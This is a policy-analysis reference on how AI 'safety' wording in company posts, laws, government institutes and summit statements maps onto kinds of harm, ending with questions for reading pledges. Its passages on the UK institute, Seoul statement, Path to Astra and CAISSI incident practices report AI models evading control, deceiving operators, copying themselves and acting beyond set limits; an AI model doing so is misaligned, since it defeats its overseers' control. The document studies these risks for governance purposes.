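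The third step is the easiest to abuse, since a generous reader can link a measure to a harm mentioned anywhere in a long document, so the explanation has to concern the same measure. If a company promises "safety testing" in its first paragraph and describes tests for help with biological weapons in its fifth, the reader can treat that help as the harm the promise refers to. If the fifth paragraph instead describes a filter for insults, the reader can't link insults to the promise, because the filter is a different measure from the testing.

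### Legal definitions to sort by

A reader needs some line above which a harm counts as catastrophic, and it is better to borrow one from a legislature than to draw one to suit the case. California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models, on 29 September 2025. The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, gives a definition with both a size and a route. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

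- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law firm behind Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. (The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.)

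If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in thousands of separate conversations and more than 50 users died over a year, those deaths would not meet California's definition, because they did not come from a "single incident" and the chatbot took none of the three routes. The legislature was deciding what frontier developers must assess and report, not which deaths are worst. The threshold is also far below extinction. An accident that killed 60 people would pass it without threatening humanity's future, so a critic concerned with existential risk should count passages about catastrophes of that size separately.

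European officials took a different approach in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu has four "specified systemic risks":

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
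- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code must always assess these four and are also expected to identify others. The drafters set no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for any of them. They also included manipulation, which can undermine an election without killing anyone or destroying property. "Systemic" and "catastrophic" are therefore not interchangeable, though the two lists overlap on weapons, loss of control and, to a large extent, cyberattacks.

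Bias, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material appear elsewhere in the code, among examples that developers should draw on when they look for further systemic risks. To qualify, such a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread at scale. A rights problem can therefore count as a systemic risk, but only if it meets these criteria. The drafters list "risks to safety" and "risks to fundamental rights" separately.

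Product safety needs a lower boundary to exclude ordinary product improvements, and the AI Act's definition of a "safety component" helps to set one. The original definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers a part that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Lawmakers found "safety function" too vague. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, they explained that providers of AI systems could not tell which parts were covered, so the high-risk rules might reach too far. The amended definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, limits safety functions to those whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The regulation's recitals, its opening explanatory notes, exclude functions that serve only user assistance, efficiency,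 automation or convenience.

Readers can apply that test to announcements. A tool that fills in office forms more accurately is a convenience, and a seller who calls it "safer" has to name an injury or loss that the accuracy prevents. The definition is less suitable for judging companies, however, because it lets the provider decide its system's intended purpose, and a company writing a press release will readily say that the purpose is safety. Readers should ignore a declared safety purpose unless the announcement names the harm to be prevented.

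### Hard cases

A company's claim that its model "refuses weapons questions" is sorted as unspecified, because it names neither the weapon nor the kind of help. A passage about refusing to help make a nerve agent belongs under catastrophic risk, while one about refusing to explain a home-made pistol belongs under product safety. The kind of help also matters. California's legislature counted only expert-level assistance and excluded information that people can find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model. Blocking a recipe from an old chemistry textbook may be sensible, but it does little to reduce catastrophic risk.

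Cyberattacks can be sorted by the scale of the harm. Protecting a customer's password is security, while preventing an attack that shuts down a whole region's hospitals is a measure against catastrophe. The two legal texts differ on whether attacks directed by people count. California counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a gang that supervised its AI tool at every step would not qualify by that route, however much damage it did. The European text explicitly includes help to malicious actors. The European approach seems better for sorting an announcement, since human supervision of the AI doesn't make an attack less harmful to its victims. A developer's promise to protect its own model from theft is security, unless the developer also says what thieves could do with the model.

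Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video, can fall into almost any category, depending on whom they depict or deceive and for what purpose. A fake voice that gets a criminal into a bank account is a security problem. A flood of fake videos meant to change how a country votes could be harmful manipulation under the European code, but it falls outside California's definition. It belongs under fairness and rights here, with a note about the European treatment. A sexual image of a real person made without consent is abusive content and goes under product safety. The European Union banned AI systems intended to produce such images, and also systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Its lawmakers called these precautions "technical safety measures" and gave examples such as training a model to refuse and filtering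 its output. A company that calls its nudity filter a safety measure is therefore using the word as European law does.

Passages about bias are sorted by what the biased system does to people. The same regulation mentions tools that score applications for public permits and can shut certain groups out of public services. An announcement about correcting those tools belongs under fairness and rights. A medical system that misses tumours in one group of patients both injures them and treats them unequally, so a passage about it goes under both headings. The European lawmakers similarly distinguished between biases that affect health and safety, those that harm fundamental rights, and those that lead to illegal discrimination.

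The term "child safety" can refer to several kinds of harm. Sexual images of children and talk that encourages a child towards suicide both belong under product safety, while collecting a child's personal data without permission belongs under fairness and rights. Some announcements mention only "protecting young people", and if nothing in the text explains the protection, the reader has to mark the passage unspecified. A harm counts as catastrophic only if the speaker describes one that is itself very large, so a large number of children using the product isn't enough.

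### Two OpenAI announcements

In September 2025, OpenAI published *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, on how ChatGPT would treat teenagers. It describes a system for estimating users' ages and stricter rules for anyone under 18. A very different OpenAI text, *Path to Astra* (2026), came out on 1 September 2026 and prepared the public for the release of Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

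The following counts are this reference's own. They cover titles, sentences and captions, and exclude "safeguard". No second reader has checked them.

| Category | Teenage users, September 2025 | *Path to Astra*, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |
| Product safety | 5 (100%) | 0 |
| Fairness and rights | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 13 (87%) |
| Unspecified | 0 | 2 (13%) |
| Total passages | 5 | 15 |

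The announcement about teenagers was easy to sort. "Teen safety" in the title and the opening sentence refers to rules that Altman describes further down, under which ChatGPT will not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even for a piece of creative writing. One sentence needed the third step because it named no harm. In it, Altman wanted adults to be able to use the tools as they like "within very broad bounds of safety". He then illustrated those bounds with flirtation and instructions for suicide, so the passage belongs under product safety. A stricter reader might also exclude "we'll play it safe" as an idiom, which would leave four passages, all still about product safety.

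Altman's text discusses privacy at length, but the fairness and rights category scores zero because he set privacy against safety. He wrote that OpenAI would put safety "ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" and conceded that adults asked for identity documents would lose some privacy. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), a companion post from the same day, has four more passages. Three concern protections for teenagers, and the fourth is a promise "to improve safety for all users" that doesn't specify a harm.

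The zero for catastrophic risk in *Path to Astra* is open to an obvious objection, because OpenAI plainly had worse harms in mind than stolen passwords. It had just placed the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wanted to stop malicious users from exploiting these abilities and to stop the model from taking unauthorized actions by itself.

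OpenAI's post called the danger "severe cyber harm" but gave no number of casualties or sum of money, so the thirteen passages count as security under the strict rule. If the reader accepts "severe" harm from attacks on critical systems as large enough, all thirteen count as catastrophic risk instead, and that category's share rises from zero to 87%. A reader who looks up "severe harm" in the framework might well accept this looser rule. It is probably closer to what OpenAI meant, and it would be unfair to use the strict count to say that the company ignored catastrophe. The strict count still supports the smaller complaint that people who read only this post can't tell how much damage OpenAI thinks Astra could do.

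Oddly, Altman was more explicit about scale in the text about teenagers. While explaining when staff might read private conversations, he mentioned "societal-scale harm like a potential massive cybersecurity incident". A search for "safety" misses this sentence because it doesn't contain the word. Only the fifth step of the procedure finds it.

Some of the thirteen could also fit other categories. OpenAI reported that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect "explicit safety restrictions", and one of its tests involved ordinary office work in which a reviewing system had just denied the model permission to do something. The passage counts as security because OpenAI had explained earlier that a misaligned model with these abilities could cause cyber harm on its own. The caption to the test counts as unspecified because OpenAI mentions looking for "a safer alternative" to the denied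 command without explaining what was dangerous about it. In the other unspecified passage, OpenAI promises details of "safety, security and alignment testing" at launch. It lists safety separately from security, so the surrounding discussion of hacking doesn't show what "safety" means beyond security.

These are the sentences on which a second reader would be most useful. The two readers should not simply report how often they agree, because with such lopsided results they would often agree by luck. If each put thirteen passages under security and two under unspecified at random, they would be expected to agree on 77% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

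κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If they agreed on 13 of the 15 passages, observed agreement would look high at 87%, but kappa would be only (0.87 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.42 using unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The results also depend on which words are counted. OpenAI used "safeguard" more than twenty times in *Path to Astra* and never in the teenage announcement, so counting that word would have made the Astra text look far more focused on safety without changing its subject. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance, since a company could mention parental controls forty times and extinction only once, in a sentence that commits it to stopping a project.

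The harms that these two texts leave out do not make either one look like safety-washing. Both make their subject clear, and few readers of *Path to Astra* would conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem of controlling AI in general. A critic might still suspect that a company talks about children to avoid harder subjects, but that suspicion is about what the company publishes over months or years. Vaishnavi J, who advises companies on the safety of young users, noted in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that OpenAI had published three posts on the subject in two weeks. One would have to count across many documents to know whether that was unusual.

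### Ten years of OpenAI's publications

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, did this for OpenAI's vocabulary. They collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of its website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted together, and added up the mentions for each year. They also had software group two- and three-word phrases by similarity of meaning, labelled the groups by hand, and read the documents that mentioned ethics. Some of their yearly totals for the website are:

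| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety, safely | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Mentions of safety rose almost elevenfold between 2022 and 2024, but these are raw totals, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. Comparing different words within the same year avoids this problem. "Risk" grew nearly as fast as "safe", which suggests that OpenAI was writing much more about dangers in general. Mentions of "alignment", the word that researchers worried about catastrophe would look for, fell from 57 to 40 over the same two years, which an increase in publishing can't explain. OpenAI may have lost interest in the subject on its website, or it may have begun to describe the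 same work as safety, but the totals don't show which. OpenAI's release of a set of testing environments called Safety Gym explains the peak in 2019.

Wilfley and colleagues think that "safety" became a hub that absorbed neighbouring concerns. In their map of the website's phrases, four groups run together:

- safety engineering and reliability;
- governance and responsible practices;
- security and resistance to attack;
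- transparency and public engagement.

In the research publications, the corresponding groups are further apart. The researchers infer that OpenAI combines these subjects into one story about "AI safety" for the general public and keeps them more distinct for specialists. The website's topic labels also suggest this. OpenAI first filed its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under "Safety & Alignment", and later under "Safety" alone. Only seven of 52 research articles labelled "Ethics & Safety" used any form of the word "ethics" in the text.

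Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that safety absorbed ethics, and they call the result significant ethics washing. Their evidence for this is weaker. The website never had more than two mentions of ethics in any year before 2024, so there was hardly any ethics vocabulary to absorb. The absence of the word also doesn't prove a lack of concern, since a developer can measure discrimination in its model without ever writing "ethics". The study does show that OpenAI's public language puts many subjects under the heading of safety, which makes it harder for readers to know what any particular mention refers to. A word count can't show how many of the 687 mentions in 2024 concerned catastrophe, so someone would have to sort them by harm to find out.

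### What seven developers test for and discuss

*Brainrot*, by Chalkidis and Søgaard, came closer to counting harms. It searched technical reports and the documents that developers published with their models from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on topics ranging from toxic language to addiction. The search covered seven model series: OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. From early on, developers wrote about discrimination, hate speech, misuse by malicious people, and violent, sexual and illegal content. They gave more attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the last two years of the period. They also wrote widely about factual errors.

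Developers wrote much less about how their products might affect ordinary users' minds. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for mentions of deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine, and of addiction to AI assistants. They found the same gap in research, where ten of some 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognition and mental health. By their account, developers neglect some everyday harms of their products. Other critics say developers also neglect existential risks. OpenAI's companion post on teenagers does mention reminders to take breaks during long sessions, a small measure against one of these everyday harms.

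They explain the gap partly by saying that companies work on what the law requires, what customers will notice, and harms that a tester can recognize in a piece of text. Dependence is harder to recognize this way than a slur, because it develops over months of conversations rather than appearing in a single answer. They admit that this explanation rests heavily on their own perception. If they are right, a developer's list of safety topics reflects the law and ease of measurement more than the developer's view of which harms are worst.

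The survey has limits as evidence in an argument about catastrophe. A topic counted as "considered" if a developer discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to do something about it, whether or not the developer then reduced the harm. Although Chalkidis and Søgaard reproduce a general classification of AI risks that is broad enough to include loss of control, they did not search for that topic. Anything a company had written about keeping its models under human control would therefore not affect its results in the survey.

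## Government bodies and summits that gained or lost the word "safety"

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Less than four months later the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies still test advanced AI, so people who follow the subject still call them AI safety institutes. Some commentators concluded that the two governments had given up on safety. Checking that conclusion requires looking at the institutes' work as well as their names, because a government can change either without the other.

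Four cases cover every combination of whether "safety" is in the title and whether catastrophic harm is addressed. Britain's institute began in 2023 with "safety" in its name and planned to test for risks including the loss of human control over AI. India's AI Safety Institute also uses the word, but its published projects concern subjects like deepfakes, bias and privacy. The American centre no longer has "safety" in its name but still studies whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The statement that governments signed at a summit in Paris in February 2025 does not have "safety" in its title or mention any catastrophic harm.

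| | Catastrophic-risk content | No catastrophic-risk content |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" in the name | UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | India's AI Safety Institute, judged by its published projects |
| No "safety" in the name | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025 | Paris summit statement, 2025 |

A single sentence about biological weapons is enough to put a body in the left-hand column. The table therefore shows only which subjects a government has taken on, not how well it deals with them.

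### The United Kingdom

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests would probably cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, weapons or large disinformation campaigns;
- societal impacts, including biased output, discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy;
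- system safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards stand up to determined attackers;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, resist intervention or help build more powerful systems.

Ministers wrote that some experts feared a loss of control with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences", and acknowledged that people disagreed about such risks. They said the institute would not regulate anyone, decide whether a company could release a model, or declare any system "safe". They also said its scope included both safety and security.

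When Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, the government said it reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Security here means national security and protection from crime, which is wider than computer security and includes some catastrophic risks. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

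Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth has a fair point about weapons and cyberattacks, which were in the founding paper, but the paper also included bias as something to test for and a possible subject of research. "Won't change" was a poor description because either the institute had been working on bias and its work was about to change, or it had never run the tests that readers of the paper expected. The government broke no firm promise, since the paper calls the four areas likely rather than certain and allows the institute to adjust its activities within its mission.

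Some journalists reported larger cuts than the government had made. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI", and Fortune (2025) added disinformation to the exclusions. The press release excluded neither disinformation nor the risks of AI in general. It did not mention loss of control, however, which may explain why people thought the institute had dropped the larger risks. Ten days later Kyle corrected that impression in a written statement to Parliament, which the website Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he told members that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

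The better-founded criticism concerned the government's priorities, including the harms it really had excluded, and the military use of AI. UKAuthority quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. He saw a pivot from safety to national security in both the renaming and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, and worried that the government institute's interests were becoming too narrow. The AI Now Institute objected to the new partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory, warning that frontier models have security weaknesses, so using them in defence could create threats to national security. Kyle's claim of continuity doesn't address Birtwhistle's concern, since the government said in the same press release that it was leaving out bias and freedom of speech.

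The institute's later work supports Kyle on catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described tests of models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and of whether users could get past their safeguards. The institute also tested skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best models' success rate on those tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but the tests cover separate steps in controlled conditions and don't show that a model would spread in the real world. The report also discusses political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots, so the institute had kept some of its interest in AI's effects on society. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

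### The United States

In the United States, some of the AI Safety Institute's stated priorities changed before its name did. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the institute, ran a consortium of outside organisations that worked with it. NIST originally opened the consortium to any organisation "interested in AI safety" that had something to contribute. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a WIRED article reprinted by EMEA Tribune, reports that NIST sent partners a new agreement in early 2025. The agreement removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, along with work on tracing where digital content comes from and labelling synthetic content. It asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

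For a few months, the institute had "safety" in its name while asking partners to agree to terms that no longer mentioned AI safety. An outsider who judged it by its name would have missed the change.

The US AI Safety Institute was renamed to match its changed priorities on 3 June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would test AI for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign adversaries' AI systems and defend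 American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

People disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece for Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a shift from reducing long-term risks and holding developers to account towards innovation, speed and global competition. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

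Each is right about a different part of the remit. It still includes testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but it also includes opposing foreign regulation, which is a trade representative's job and fits poorly with independent testing. The word "demonstrable" also matters, because a laboratory can demonstrate today that a model gives useful advice on a toxin, while most scenarios in which people lose control of AI concern future systems. The department did not list loss of control among its examples.

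The testing grew in 2026. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine models before their public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do when they don't refuse. Officials from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre set up in November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities.

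Later that month NIST also removed "safety" from the consortium's name, and wrote that the renamed group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and AI adoption. But in the same announcement it restarted the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security, which deals with catastrophic risk. Another of the six task groups has "bias effects" in its title, though its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

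#### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The centre's name changed again after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new communications. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, at least until Congress passes another. The term could therefore apply to a program that predicts which library books will be overdue.

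AI researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses people at practically everything, and many arguments about human extinction are about such systems. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who calls the label "just marketing", and the ethicist Simon Coghlan, who says it exaggerates what AI can currently do. The White House responds that the technology has far outgrown what people imagined when they first called it artificial intelligence. Neither critic accuses the government of overstating safety, but someone who knows only the researchers' meaning could easily think CAISSI exists to set safety standards for superhuman machines, a task no one has given it.

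CAISSI's work has nevertheless moved a little closer to the problem of controlling AI. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They cover incidents during training and testing in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction and undermine the limits set by their operators. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions steps such as shutting down the behaviour and confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work. That same month Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

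#### A remit without the means

A government can give a body a serious remit but too few resources to carry it out. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre's guidance is public, but it has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, so outsiders can no longer check its test results. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

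Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear the White House will soften findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

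Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to settle in secret. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He mostly objects that the public cannot see how the government reaches its decisions, and he doesn't use the term "safety-washing". The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

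### India

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It works as a hub, with universities and other partners doing much of the research. The projects come from the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The mission chose eight projects in October 2024, before the institute existed, and five more in 2025.

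The first eight projects covered machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data), synthetic data, reducing bias, explaining a model's decisions, protecting privacy, certifying ethical AI, auditing algorithms, and testing AI against governance standards. Of the later five, three dealt with detecting deepfakes or forgeries, one with gender bias in language models that advise farmers, and one with tools for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses. None of the projects is aimed at preventing catastrophic harm. The attack tools could help with that, and so could unlearning if someone used it to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the government did not choose the projects for those purposes.

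This fits the broad concept of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, and Indian officials have been open about the subjects they picked. A charge of safety-washing would require that someone took the institute's name to mean India was testing frontier models for catastrophic capabilities. Foreign officials are the most likely to make that mistake, because the British and American institutes had already given "AI safety institute" that meaning. Indian policy also covers more than these projects. The IT ministry's governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include loss of control among the risks India should take into account.

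### Four summits

The summits dropped the word "safety" sooner than the institutes did. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its successors were the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At each summit, governments signed a non-binding text.

| Text | "Safe" or "safety" in the title | Harms named | What governments undertook |
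|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, in the name of the summit | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology; also bias, privacy and disinformation | To study the risks together and develop policies suited to them |
| Seoul ministerial statement | Yes | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | To work out, with companies and others, when a model's risks become severe |
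| Paris statement | No | Concentrated markets, damage to the reliability of information, energy use, effects on work | To continue working on information and transparency, and to study AI's use of energy |
| New Delhi declaration | No | General concerns about security and trust | To support voluntary projects, many of them about access to AI |

Among the summits, the label tracks the content. Bletchley and Seoul belong in the top left of the two-by-two table, and Paris and New Delhi in the bottom right. The institutes are the exception, perhaps because their staff and continuing projects outlast a change of name, whereas each host government starts a summit text almost from scratch.

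The Seoul ministers were the most specific. They described models that might deceive people, get round safeguards or copy themselves without permission, and they agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. Heads of government issued a shorter declaration at the same summit, and companies made separate commitments. The declaration also had "safe" in its title but was much vaguer about harms, so a critic needs to specify which Seoul text they mean.

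#### Too narrow and too thin

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil-society organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called it a "missed opportunity" that focused on remote existential risks and was dominated by the companies that build the systems. They wanted more attention to people fired by algorithms or wrongly profiled for loans. The government had invited some civil-society groups and held preparatory events with bodies such as the Royal Society, which partly answers the complaint about who took part but doesn't address the agenda.

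The signatories' criticism applies more to the meeting than to the declaration. Governments at Bletchley mentioned fairness, bias, privacy and human rights, but said their special purpose was to deal with frontier AI. The signatories thought the narrow focus Sunak had advertised was the wrong one, but they did not claim he was hiding it.

The Paris summit drew the opposite complaint. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called it a "missed opportunity" and said that governments needed to treat the risks of advanced AI with more urgency. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, thought leaders had missed a chance to take the major risks seriously. In the Paris statement, governments praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. The organisers had, however, made "trust in AI" one of the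 summit's five themes, and Bengio's report was prepared for the meeting.

Criticism of the Paris statement supports a charge of neglect better than one of deception. France had called the event an "action" summit and the signatories called their text a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, so nobody who read the titles would have expected a plan to prevent human extinction. It is harder to tell whether governments that had promised at Bletchley to keep working on frontier risks were still doing so. The Paris text is weak evidence on that, because they could have continued the work in their institutes.

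Refusing to sign is also weak evidence, because a country could refuse the Paris statement for saying too little about dangerous AI or for saying too much. The United States and Britain both declined to sign. Fortune reported this alongside the American vice-president's call at the summit for less regulation, but Britain said its reasons were that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little about the harder questions of national security.

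### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which makes it hard to argue in Chinese, as English speakers can, about whether "security" is the narrower term. *Guojia anquan* is national security, *wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, and *anquan shengchan* is safety at work. A translator has to render *rengong zhineng anquan* as either "AI safety" or "AI security", and the choice can make the same policy look like a response to extinction risk or a measure against hackers.

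Two documents from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards show how broad the meaning of "safety" can be. In February 2024 the committee published basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services, usually translated as "security requirements". They list 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. Much of the list is political censorship, and much of the rest concerns fairness and product safety. None of the 31 is a catastrophic risk. But elsewhere in the document, the committee told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons. That passage is enough to put the document in the left-hand column of the two-by-two table.

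In September 2024 the same committee published a framework for governing AI *anquan*, this time with the official English title "AI Safety Governance Framework". Like the first document, it covers biased output and leaked data, but it also lists among the main risks the catastrophic dangers that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and that future AI might escape human control. A search of English translations for "safety" would find the second document and might miss the first, while a search for *anquan* finds both without distinguishing between them.

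Whether a Chinese text belongs in the top or bottom row of the two-by-two table depends on the translator. A reader can still sort each passage into a column by the harm it describes, keeping the Chinese word beside the English one. It would be unfair to accuse Chinese officials of presenting censorship as "safety" if a foreign translator chose the English word. But a ministry that chooses "safety" for its own English version is responsible for what English readers will take the word to mean, just as a company is.

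### When a new name misleads

A government that removes "safety" from a name is claiming less than before, so the removal can hardly overstate how safe it is making anyone. Critics of such a change usually mean that the government has abandoned something. They may be right, and they can show it by comparing the old remit with the new one. Britain dropped bias from its remit, and the United States dropped fairness and began promoting its industry. In both cases the new name describes the change reasonably well, and "Standards and Innovation" describes it quite directly.

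Officials' statements about a renaming can mislead the public even when the new name is accurate. The clearest example here is Kyle's assurance that the institute's work would not change, which was roughly true of its work on biological weapons but false of its testing for discrimination.

A government body can also keep the word "safety" while dropping the work, which is more dangerous than the reverse because no announcement draws attention to the change. The US institute came close to this in early 2025, although WIRED's report concerned an agreement with outside partners and does not show what the institute's own staff were doing. Detecting such a change requires comparing documents such as membership agreements, project lists and budgets with the previous year's.

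## Reading what a safety pledge commits its signers to

An announcement can name the worst harms that AI might cause, and even include twenty pages on biological weapons, without committing anyone to a particular action. Once a reader has sorted the harms in a text, the next step is to work out what its signers have to do. It is best to ask the following questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones pointless.

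1. Who must act? Readers can hold a named company or officer to a promise, but not "the industry" or "stakeholders".
2. How strong is the verb? People who draft technical standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. Companies mostly write "will" where a standard would have "shall". "Aim to" and "strive to" promise only an effort.
3. What triggers the action? A date, a test result or an incident will do, as long as an outsider could recognise it.
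4. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
5. Who checks that the signer acted, who pays the checker, and does anyone outside see the result?
6. What happens after a breach?
7. Who can change the text, and do they have to announce the change?

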